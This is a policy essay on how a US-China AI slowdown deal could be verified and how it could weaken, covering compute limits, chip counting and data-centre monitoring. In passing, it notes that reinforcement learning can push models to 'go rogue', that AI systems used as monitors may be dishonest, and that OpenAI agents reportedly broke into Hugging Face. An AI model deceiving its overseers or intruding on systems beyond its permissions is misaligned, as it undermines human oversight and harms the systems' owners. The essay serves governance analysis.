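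Compute thresholds weaken over time because developers can get more capability from the same compute every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. On that trend, in a little over four years (ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2), a run at MIRI's lower threshold would match what a run at the upper threshold, which is 100 times higher, achieves now. Anyone could then train, without asking permission, a model as good as the best one the treaty allowed at the start. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

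This is why MIRI would restrict research as well. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve. But nobody can count ideas, and officials would have to judge which research is dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that the ban may have to cover a fairly broad range of AI research.

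Reasoning models are a further problem for compute limits because they give better answers when they compute for longer during use. Scher and colleagues treat this as an early sign that large training runs may become less important.

A limit on tested capabilities avoids these problems, since a test doesn't depend on how a model gained its abilities. But developers have to train a model before anyone can test it, and nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. If a model exceeds the limit, it already exists and somebody has to guard it. A limit would also give companies, which now compete for high scores, a reason to want low ones. Governments could reduce the risk of overshooting by raising the limit in small steps, though they would then have to negotiate more often.

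In November 2026 OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed limits based on a single number, perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a deal would set a floor and lower it over time. Developers already track perplexity during pretraining, and it usually falls smoothly, so inspectors could see when a model was approaching the floor.

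Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published on December 4, 2026. He gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting text. The shift towards reinforcement learning could be serious, because Choussat and Khoja list its tendency to encourage models to go rogue among the main unsolved problems in AI safety. Kaplan's objections seem right if perplexity is the only limit, but a perplexity limit might still work for pretraining if the deal limited post-training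 separately.

A deal could also limit how companies use their compute. According to 80,000 Hours, one idea on the AI Futures Project's policy wishlist is to make companies use 80% of their compute for serving customers and only 20% for research and development. The leading companies now use about half for research, so this rule would initially cut their research compute by about 60%. But if their total compute doubles every seven months, as the world's supply does, their research compute would return to its previous level in a little over nine months. A cap on the amount of research compute would restrict companies for longer than a cap on its share.

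### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start at the chip factories. Under Plan A, the United States and China would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to send them only to licensed customers, and both countries would send auditors to check. Choussat and Khoja propose that the leading producers hand over detailed records of what they made and sold. Inspectors could then subtract the chips scrapped and the chips declared from the chips produced to find how many are missing.

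The parties would also have to declare the chips they already own. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though these soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. Neither government would simply believe the other's declaration, so investigators would compare it with sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblower reports. They could also use satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines these as an independent check on data centres whose owners publish little about them.

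The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips in this way, according to Astral Codex Ten. The figure is plausible because large data centres are hard to hide, and 80,000 Hours reports that about 99% of AI compute sits in sites big enough to declare. But it is a forecast, and no two governments have attempted such a count together. The missing 1.5% would still amount to about three million H100-equivalents in Plan A's scenario, which has about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

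Even a complete count of chips would not show whether they do only what their makers claim. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to detect tampering between design and factory, found that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several techniques and focusing on the chips where tampering would do the most harm.

### Inspecting data centres and their workloads

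Inspectors could enforce a complete halt with fairly crude methods. If a deal forbids all large-scale research and training, they need to locate the chips and check that nobody is using them for those purposes. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, notes that this would not require digital access to anyone's computers. A slowdown is harder to check because it permits some training, which inspectors have to distinguish from the training it forbids.

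Plan A would make compliance easier to check by separating two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers, and only the models' answers could leave. Companies would do all their training and experiments in research data centres, where the governments would concentrate their checks. Most of the world's AI use could then continue without inspectors having to understand it, as long as the inference centres could not be used to train anything.

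Companies will not want foreign inspectors to read their code or their customers' messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device would compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data even slightly. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the company would keep the data. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, the inspectors could later choose some records at random and require the company to feed them into a secure system. The system would report on the records in a format agreed beforehand and reveal nothing else.

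Random checks can catch a large violation even if inspectors check only a small share of the records. If they check a fraction *f* of all records, and a forbidden training run leaves traces in *k* records, the chance of finding at least one trace is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. For example, if they check 1% and the run leaves traces in 500 records, they have a 99% chance of finding it. This assumes that the devices recorded everything and that the secure system can identify a forbidden workload. Engineers have not yet shown either at full scale.

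Several of the necessary tools do not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* presented a gateway design in April 2026, but no demonstration device had been built yet. According to 80,000 Hours, engineers also need to build auditing tools that protect privacy and kits that would restrict a data centre to inference. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls on chips, but expect inspectors to need constant physical access until those controls exist.

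Some early versions are being tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the engineering firm's own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips, which checks declared computations by repeating some of them. The startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including the failures. This is more informative than a demonstration by the manufacturer. But these tests involve only a few racks, far fewer than a data centre the size of a town would hold.

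Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Time may be more of a problem. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, Plan A accepts that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier, more frantic and more expensive, but would still recommend it.

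Choussat and Khoja don't think governments need to wait. AI companies already keep logs of experiments and chip use, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could read these records. This would expose trade secrets to a rival state, but Choussat and Khoja reply that such secrets already leak through published research, espionage and staff who change jobs.

That argument works better for two frightened governments than for two that are only somewhat concerned. A spy works hard to get some of a company's secrets, while whole-lab inspection would legally give a rival nearly all of them. Inspectors would also have too much material to search easily. They could have AI agents search it for breaches, and Choussat and Khoja suggest using either the company's own systems or trusted outside ones. The company's own systems would be a poor choice if the deal exists partly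 because nobody can be sure those systems are honest.

Thorough monitoring also worries people who aren't violating the deal. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, would give governments physical access to almost everything that runs through AI. In the scenario, only 100,000 H100-equivalents come with a guarantee that nobody keeps customers' data, while as many as 100 billion have no such guarantee. One of the plan's authors replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under a race. The first point is more useful, because a government could write a larger private share into the deal.

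### Publishing the research

Plan A calls for almost all AI research to be public, partly because this would make the rules easier to enforce. A METR evaluator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how hard it is to assess AI companies without this openness. METR had to justify each question by linking it to a specific risk, so it could not ask a company to describe its training process just to see what it might learn. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers and could redact them. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the plans.

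Total research transparency, as the AI Futures Project calls it, would let anyone read the code and see the experiments in the research data centres. Outsiders could buy computing time there and run experiments on half-trained models. If a company broke a rule, its rivals would have the expertise and the motive to point it out. Companies would also have less reason to look for risky new methods, since everyone else could copy any new method at once.

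Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, would stay secret, because anyone who obtained them could run the model. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would limit the data leaving each research data centre to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. About 31 terabytes could still leave each centre in a year, so the speed limit would do little to protect any but the largest models, and security would depend largely on the public record.

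Publishing the research would help covert projects too. The AI Futures Project has roughly estimated how much would leak under three arrangements. In one, "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a secure area and send out redacted reports. In another, "algorithmic security", they cannot leave or communicate with the outside. One of the plan's authors combined these estimates for algorithms with some for model weights, assuming that each accounts for half of all progress, so total leakage is 0.5 × algorithms leaked + 0.5 × weights leaked.

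| Arrangement | Algorithms leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

These figures are guesses, and the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* asks security experts to improve the ones for algorithms. The plan favors publication because, by these estimates, moving from filtered to total transparency gives away another 14 percentage points of progress but more than doubles what outsiders can learn about safety. It accepts that tradeoff because it considers bad regulation more dangerous than covert projects. Someone more worried about covert projects would favor less transparency.

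MIRI would restrict the kind of research that Plan A would make public. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for going further, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced results. The commenter feared that open research would lead to an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Kokotajlo was open to tighter restrictions but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Another participant pointed out that if inspectors from both countries learned of such an algorithm, either government could secretly use it. Keeping the algorithm from the public would not stop these governments, which are the most capable potential cheats.

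Besides openness, Plan A relies on slowing the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. The follow-up post *Plan A* describes an alternative that would limit compute and let algorithms improve. The post predicts that this would be easier to enforce, and it would leave less unused compute for a race if the deal collapsed. But it would let the danger from small, hidden clusters grow faster.

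### How much a covert project could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that at the start of Plan A, China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute to a covert project without giving the United States clear evidence. This is the median estimate, with an 80% confidence range of 0.1–1.4%, and it assumes that both governments are competent. The group has looked less closely at a covert American project but thinks it could be about the same size.

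How dangerous a covert project with 0.5% of compute would be depends on what lawful developers are allowed to do. In 2029, that share would be about a million H100-equivalents, enough to reach MIRI's upper threshold in roughly 40 minutes. A project of that size would gravely threaten a pause, because lawful developers would not be advancing. Under Plan A, lawful projects would have around 100 times as much compute for research and would keep adding to it. The covert project could copy their published algorithms but would still have far fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that even a project with 1.5% of compute would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

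One of Plan A's authors puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20%. Plan A gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10% chance of victory. The two estimates are compatible because the lower one applies to a specific scenario in which the United States does most things right, while the higher one includes near misses. Both are personal judgements with little evidence behind them, because nobody has run a deal of this kind.

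The scenario concludes that a covert project with such poor odds would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog counters that China could gain by signing the deal and cheating while the Americans slow down. A covert project might therefore be attractive even if it would almost certainly lose the race to superintelligence. This is a fair point about motives, but China would also be slowing its own lawful projects and would risk losing the deal's benefits if anyone found out.

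### Who settles a disagreement

Inspectors can establish what a company is doing, but governments still have to decide whether it is acceptable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for this. In the scenario's own example, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the method because tests before release would no longer show what a model might be able to do later. Chinese regulators think the method is acceptable. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

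Plan A would leave the two sides to settle disputes by bargaining, with the power to destroy each other's new data centres if that failed. International agreements usually try to avoid this. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute system meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. The critic doubts that governments would sign a deal without knowing what steps came between bargaining and force. The critic also doubts that the omission is an accident, since a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing.

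One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thought that until then, governments that can see each other's research and handle problems case by case, however imperfectly, would be better off than they are now. The critic answered that the lack of structure could stop governments from joining. Radar can show both sides that a nuclear missile is in the air, but the warning of a dangerous AI system might be a report from experts who disagree.

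The critic is right about this gap, and MIRI's Executive Council would only partly fill it. A council of two has no majority, so it would deadlock over the same cases. The deal therefore needs a rule for what happens during a deadlock. If both governments must agree to raise the capability ceiling, it stays where it is until they do. But if both must agree to ban a new training method, a company can keep using it during a deadlock, as the Chinese company could until Xi gave way. Requiring both governments to approve certain kinds of new method before companies use them would make disputes less dangerous. It would also let either government delay the other's useful inventions, and they would have to agree beforehand on which kinds need approval.

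### Evidence that officials would rather explain away

A clear rule is little use if the people in charge do not want to find a breach. In *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, John Jerome argues that someone always has to interpret the evidence. An official must decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or part of a covert project, and whether a developer's safety argument is sound or wishful. Jerome notes that in Plan A's failure scenarios the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer too much to companies, or leaders approve a risky system because they are biased towards their own success.

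Jerome accepts that Plan A can rely on incentives, rather than officials' virtue, to prevent deliberate breaches of the compute rules. A country has good reason not to cheat if it would lose its new data centres. But incentives do less to stop an official from honestly persuading himself that a worrying result is harmless. They may encourage him to do so, because announcing a breach could end a deal that his government values.

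Jerome proposes a code of conduct for decision-makers, starting with telling the truth even when doing so has bad consequences. The code would do no harm, but officials who are fooling themselves will usually believe they are following it. Publishing the research would probably help more. If the logs are public, a regulator who dismisses a problem has to answer academics, rival companies and foreign governments who have read the same logs. Whole-lab inspection lacks this protection, since only the inspectors and their governments see the evidence. Publication would help less with a covert project, because much of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies, which are often reluctant to reveal what they know for fear of exposing their sources and methods.

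## How an agreement weakens or ends

A country might join a slowdown deal for good reasons and find a few years later that those reasons no longer apply, because its leaders, its technology or its strength relative to its rival have changed. As Friedman points out, inspections would not give it new reasons to stay. Political scientists have studied the same problem in arms control, and a simple model explains much of it.

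### When restraint pays

Governments face the same prisoner's dilemma that keeps AI companies racing, but two governments in a deal face it again every period and can react to what the other did before. Suppose each government gets *R* per period while both show restraint and *P* while both race. A government that cheats gets *T* per period for *k* periods, until the other notices, and from then on both race. Here *T* > *R* > *P*. Each government values later payoffs less, so it multiplies a payoff by *d*, a number between 0 and 1, for every period it has to wait.

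Restraint is then worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating brings *T* for *k* periods and *P* in every later one, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* *d*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Take *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. The right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, a government will keep its promise if the other side would notice a breach within six periods, but not if it would take seven. Now suppose cheating on AI is much more tempting, and *T* is 21. The right-hand side rises to 0.9, and a government will keep its promise only if the other side would notice a breach within one period. If a period is three months, inspectors have three months to find a breach instead of eighteen.

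Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same rule for continuous time. Under this rule, deals are easier to enforce when monitoring is quick and racing is harmful. Fearon also shows that lopsided deals are harder to enforce. If one government gets 4 per period and the other gets 2, instead of 3 each, the disadvantaged one will tolerate a lag of only two periods. The favored one would tolerate thirteen, but the deal breaks if either government cheats. A weak country may still accept poor terms if a race would hurt it badly. With *P* = −1, the disadvantaged government would again tolerate six periods.

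The weight on the future also depends on how likely the deal is to survive. Suppose both governments think it has a 0.9 chance of surviving each period, and that both will race if it doesn't. The effective weight on the next period is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the tolerable lag falls from six periods to three. If *T* is 21, even a lag of one period is too long.

An agreement can therefore collapse because governments expect it to. If inspectors need four periods to find a breach, complying is the better choice only while a government gives the deal at least a 93% chance of surviving each period. A drop in confidence from 95% to 92% would make cheating the better choice. The other government can work this out too, and its own confidence then falls. Fearon adds that governments which expect any agreement to fail have no reason to negotiate seriously, and may sign one they do not intend to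 observe.

### When punishment comes too late

The model assumes that a cheat who gets caught goes back to an even race. That is reasonable for tariffs but may be wrong for AI, where the cheat may still be ahead. Let *W* be what the cheat gets per period after discovery, and put it in place of *P*. If *W* is at least as large as *R*, the right-hand side is 1 or more, and even a one-period lag is too long. The threat of punishment no longer works because the cheat does at least as well after being caught as it would by complying.

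In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a secret intelligence explosion under Plan A might last a week or less once enough compute has accumulated, so detection that took several days could come too late. The cheating party could also copy its model weights and algorithms elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres. A government that fears another will cheat this way has a reason to cheat first.

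It is unclear how large *W* would be. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, raises the possibility that the race is not winner-take-all, and that finishing third just means being a billionaire while the winners are trillionaires. In that case punishment can still deter. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *W* = 2, a government would tolerate a lag of three periods, half as long as before. Much depends on whether a country caught with a lead of a few weeks can make that lead permanent, which is also unknown.

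### Monitoring that gives away too much

Better monitoring would shorten the lag, but governments often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why with a model in which one country can try to arm in secret and another can watch it. The watching country needs enough access to catch an attempt before it succeeds. But the same access may show it where to strike or how to compete, and if it learns too much, it will gain more by using the information than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible if catching an attempt in time requires more access than the watched country can safely give.

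An agreement needs more monitoring when cheating can succeed quickly and would greatly change the balance of power, and when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary civilian work. All of these conditions apply to AI. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers, and it probably contains other secrets that its government wants to keep from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found this conflict between transparency and security in negotiations between the two world wars, during the Cold War and with Iraq. The limits that governments accepted were mostly on things they could count from outside, such as large warships. Better technology may not solve the problem, because it can help spies as much as inspectors (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021).

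One of Coe and Vaynman's results seems to contradict Davidson. If monitoring revealed violations and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, even if one side could quickly build a decisive weapon. The victim would see the violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so signing would not leave it worse off. But this assumes that the deal has not made the victim's position worse in the meantime. Under Plan A it might have, because both sides would have accumulated compute and the leading country would have shared its algorithms, and in that case perfect monitoring would not be enough.

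A level of openness that is acceptable when a deal begins can also become unacceptable later. As AI becomes more powerful, cheating becomes more tempting, so each side needs to see more of what the other is doing. But each side also becomes less willing to allow this, because the secrets in its data centres are more valuable.

### A new government

An election can replace the leader who negotiated a deal with one who never wanted it. The new leader gets little credit for keeping the terms and may have campaigned against them. He might appoint sceptics to the inspection agency, order a review, demand better terms and then give notice of withdrawal. A single US administration left two arms-control treaties, one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and one on observation flights in 2020, as the Dutch think tank HCSS (2024) recounts.

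Plan A would have to last through many changes of leadership. It would run from 2029 to 2040, with American presidential elections in 2032, 2036 and 2040. China has no contested elections, but Xi Jinping would turn 87 in 2040, so a succession is likely there too. His successor might want to prove his independence from foreigners or to avoid a crisis in his first years, and it is hard to guess which.

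An agreement could weaken well before a new leader takes office. If a candidate who opposes the deal leads in the polls, the other country will think the deal is less likely to survive and will immediately have less reason to hold back. It may quietly prepare to race in case the candidate wins. Campaign promises to withdraw are therefore an early warning sign, as are unfilled posts at the inspection agency and sudden interest in the treaty's withdrawal clause.

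### A shift in relative power

The terms of a deal reflect what each side could have got without it at the time of signing. If one side later grows stronger, it will want better terms. Fearon describes how this leads to renegotiation, with one party threatening to stop cooperating unless the terms improve. The declining side could give way, but concessions may strengthen the rising side further and lead it to demand more. Tingley explains that a rising side cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. The declining side may then prefer a damaging fight now, while it is still ahead. Caring about the future usually helps cooperation, but here it makes cooperation harder, because a declining side that cares about the future has more to fear from its later weakness.

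Plan A would deliberately bring about a shift of this kind. According to Forethought, the United States would start with about 80% of the world's compute and China with 8%. By 2040 their shares would be 35% and 20%, and other countries would hold the rest. The American lead over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. An American president in 2035 could conclude from this trend that each further year of restraint weakened the United States.

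The first signs would probably be complaints about fairness. One side might ask for a larger share of chips, or refuse to discuss the next rise in the capability limit until it got a concession on trade. Talks could then drag on. In Fearon's model, the longer governments expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, because they would benefit from better terms for longer. Meanwhile, both governments would have reason to prepare for failure, and one that sees its rival preparing may act before the talks end.

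### Exemptions for companies

Companies can weaken a limit without breaking it by persuading officials to make exceptions. American controls on selling AI chips to China are an example. Like a slowdown deal, they restrict a very profitable industry for the sake of security.

Nvidia first adapted to the rules by designing a chip, the H20, to stay within the American limits for China (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. That December, lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a massive win for Nvidia. Five days after that report, Trump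 announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

The rule that followed in January looked careful. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials would consider each application separately. Sellers had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Buyers had to screen their own customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", a principle that could also justify tighter controls.

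Nvidia's lobbying budget rose to $4.9 million in 2025, seven times the previous year's, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's general counsel spoke to government officials several times a day. Kessler later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

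The public did not learn how many exceptions the bureau had granted until November 2026, when a committee chairman used a legal power to publish the licensing data. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the bureau approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Both are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says support the Chinese military.

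Far fewer chips arrived. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing was also granting one at a time. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. For several months, China's restrictions on its own companies probably did more to keep the chips out than US export restrictions did.

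Davidson says Nvidia got the government to remove export controls, and cites this as a preview of the pressure against enforcing a slowdown deal. That overstates Nvidia's success, since sellers still need a licence. The administration was also partly receptive already, because it thought sales would strengthen American technology and wanted a 25% payment on them. Congress has been pushing back. In January a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict exports of certain chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that by November, after a spy scandal, lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on the subject. But it took the scandal to give tighter controls this much momentum.

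In a slowdown deal, a foreign government would be watching and could object to exemptions. It might also ask for the same exemptions for its own companies, which would look like cooperation. If the two governments kept trading exemptions, the limit could rise a long way without either breaking a promise. Early signs of this include a switch from fixed rules to case-by-case approval and temporary waivers that officials keep renewing.

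### An ambiguous breach that nobody answers

Suppose inspectors find that 20,000 chips are missing from a declared data centre. The host government blames a bookkeeping error and promises to investigate. The other government suspects a covert project but can't prove it. Its main punishment would be to destroy billions of dollars' worth of the host's data centres, and it would lose its own in return, so it waits for more evidence. If no punishment follows, the host government learns how large an anomaly its rival will tolerate, and the next one may be larger.

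In the model, *k* counts the periods until the other side responds, including any delay after it notices the breach. If inspectors find a breach after three periods and ministers then argue about it for four, the lag is seven, which is too long even in the mildest example. Davidson thinks hesitation is the weakest point of mutually assured compute destruction. The victim would be certain to suffer enormous economic costs, and it would still be behind because the cheat would have saved its weights and algorithms. It would go ahead only if it remained strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was too dangerous to risk.

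A government may also keep quiet about a breach it is sure of. Coe and Vaynman call this a disclosure dilemma. If the government publishes its evidence, the cheat learns how it was caught and can hide better next time, and other members may decide that it is foolish to keep complying. Protesting privately is safer, but it leaves everyone else thinking that the deal works. Early signs might include anomalies that stay unresolved for months and inspection reports that become vaguer with each draft.

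A false alarm could also end a deal within a day. Friedman warns that data centres placed within a rival's reach create pressure to use them or lose them, so one side might respond to a false alarm by seizing or destroying them before anyone had established what happened.

### Limits that no longer fit the technology

Once a deal limits one thing, developers have a reason to improve everything else. Nvidia did this with the H20, and an AI company under a cap on training compute could do the same with better data or teams of agents. This wouldn't require bad faith, because finding more efficient methods is an ordinary part of the company's work.

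The parties could close such a gap by changing the limit, but the side that gains more from the gap has little reason to agree. It can argue, correctly, that its companies have followed the rules. Fearon notes that events nobody foresaw make it unclear what counts as breaking an agreement. If negotiators take two years to settle each dispute and a new method appears every year, the limit will keep falling further behind.

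Outsiders can spot this kind of weakening relatively easily. If scores on capability tests keep rising while declared training compute stays flat, the deal is limiting the wrong thing. Another sign would be models or chips clustered just below a threshold.

### Cheaper training and hidden hardware

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a covert project needs. Suppose the first dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. A thousand hidden H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ useful operations in a year, or one-eightieth of that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, the thousand chips could train an equally dangerous system in a year once algorithms have improved for about four years. The 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep could do the same after about eight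 years.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If limits on research cut the annual improvement factor from 3 to 1.5, the wait would be almost 11 years for a thousand chips and 21 years for 16 chips. A deal that counts chips well but doesn't limit research would therefore end much sooner than one would expect from its inspection record.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an edited conversation from August 2026, contains a stronger version of this argument. Antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, says that a huge amount of untracked compute already exists, and that a serious threat of regulation would raise its black-market price and immediately scatter it. Antra argues that few people now do research on small clusters because they expect the leading companies to get the same results first. A deal that held those companies back would remove that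 reason not to try. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI system is useful every day even if its owner keeps it secret. Antra guesses that someone would defect from limits on training within three or four years.

This guess is probably too pessimistic about the first few years if inspectors can find nearly all existing chips, because lawful projects would be far ahead. But Plan A would hold those projects at expert level in the late 2030s, which could give a slow covert project time to catch up. Rising black-market chip prices would be a warning sign, as would small groups matching last year's best models on cheap hardware.

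### Countries that never joined

A deal between the United States and China would leave out many countries at first. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the case for Plan A, say that it would ultimately need every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Countries that stay out can attract developers, researchers and investors who dislike the limits. Their projects would initially be too small to matter, but as they grew, the members would have to offer these countries good enough terms to join, threaten them, or loosen their own limits to avoid falling behind.

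Outsiders also weaken the members' commitment to each other, because restraint improves safety less when an outsider is racing. In the model, this lowers *R*. If *R* falls from 3 to 2 for both members, each will tolerate a lag of only two periods instead of six, even though neither has done anything wrong.

Even outsiders who eventually join can make a deal harder to enforce. Davidson gives the example of Europe catching up with the frontier. If some of its data centres were within China's reach and the rest within America's, neither country could disable all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to do its part, and could not stop a joint European and Chinese intelligence explosion. More countries and companies would reach this position during the 2030s, as they acquired compute and published algorithms. Large orders for chips and power equipment in countries without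 inspectors would give some warning.

### Fading fear after quiet years

If a deal works, people may conclude that they never needed it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports that the mood among AI researchers changed sharply after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It would probably take several such incidents to bring about a slowdown deal. After five years without an incident, voters and ministers would remember the deal's drawbacks better than the danger. Legislators would cut the inspectors' budget, and the best engineers would leave for more interesting work. Officials would approve doubtful requests because the last ten had turned out fine.

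In the model, fading fear makes a race look less bad, which raises *P*. On the scale used in the other examples, with *T* = 5 and *R* = 3, a rise in *P* from 1 to 2 cuts the tolerable lag from six periods to three. Monitoring would have to become twice as fast just as governments were losing interest in paying for it.

Fear might fade less under a slowdown than under a pause, since AI would still become visibly more capable each year. But this visible progress would also make the benefits of going faster more obvious. A deal is probably more likely to last if it offers governments something besides protection from an AI takeover. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful arms limits have served several purposes at once: disarmament, a more stable balance, and advantage over a rival. A government that had stopped worrying about rogue AI might stay in a slowdown deal for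 access to chips, or because it still feared war over AI.

### Why impairment is harder to see and answer

Most of these routes impair a deal before they end it, and several may never end it at all.

| Route | Usual result | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| New government | Dissolution | A notice of withdrawal |
| Shift in relative power | Dissolution, if new talks fail | Demands for better terms |
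| Exemptions for companies | Impairment | Little, unless someone publishes the licences |
| Unanswered breach | Impairment | Nothing, if both governments keep quiet |
| Outdated limits | Impairment | Better models that all comply |
| Cheaper training | Impairment | Nothing, until someone uses a hidden system |
| Countries outside | Impairment, then perhaps dissolution | New data centres and models abroad |
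| Fading fear | Impairment, then perhaps dissolution | Smaller budgets and fewer inspections |

Impairment is harder to establish than withdrawal, which an identifiable party makes on a specific date. It is a matter of degree, and measuring it would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without the deal, which nobody can observe. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could not determine precisely how much progress there had sped up. Two governments arguing over how fast AI would have advanced without a deal would have far more room to disagree, and each could choose the estimate that suited it.

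The people best placed to notice impairment often have reasons not to mention it. Companies profit from their exemptions, and regulators would have to admit that they had granted too many. A government whose developers benefit from an outdated limit is unlikely to complain about it. One side may also know much more than the other. If only Beijing knows about a covert Chinese project, the deal is impaired for both countries, but only Washington is still slowing down because it believes the deal works.

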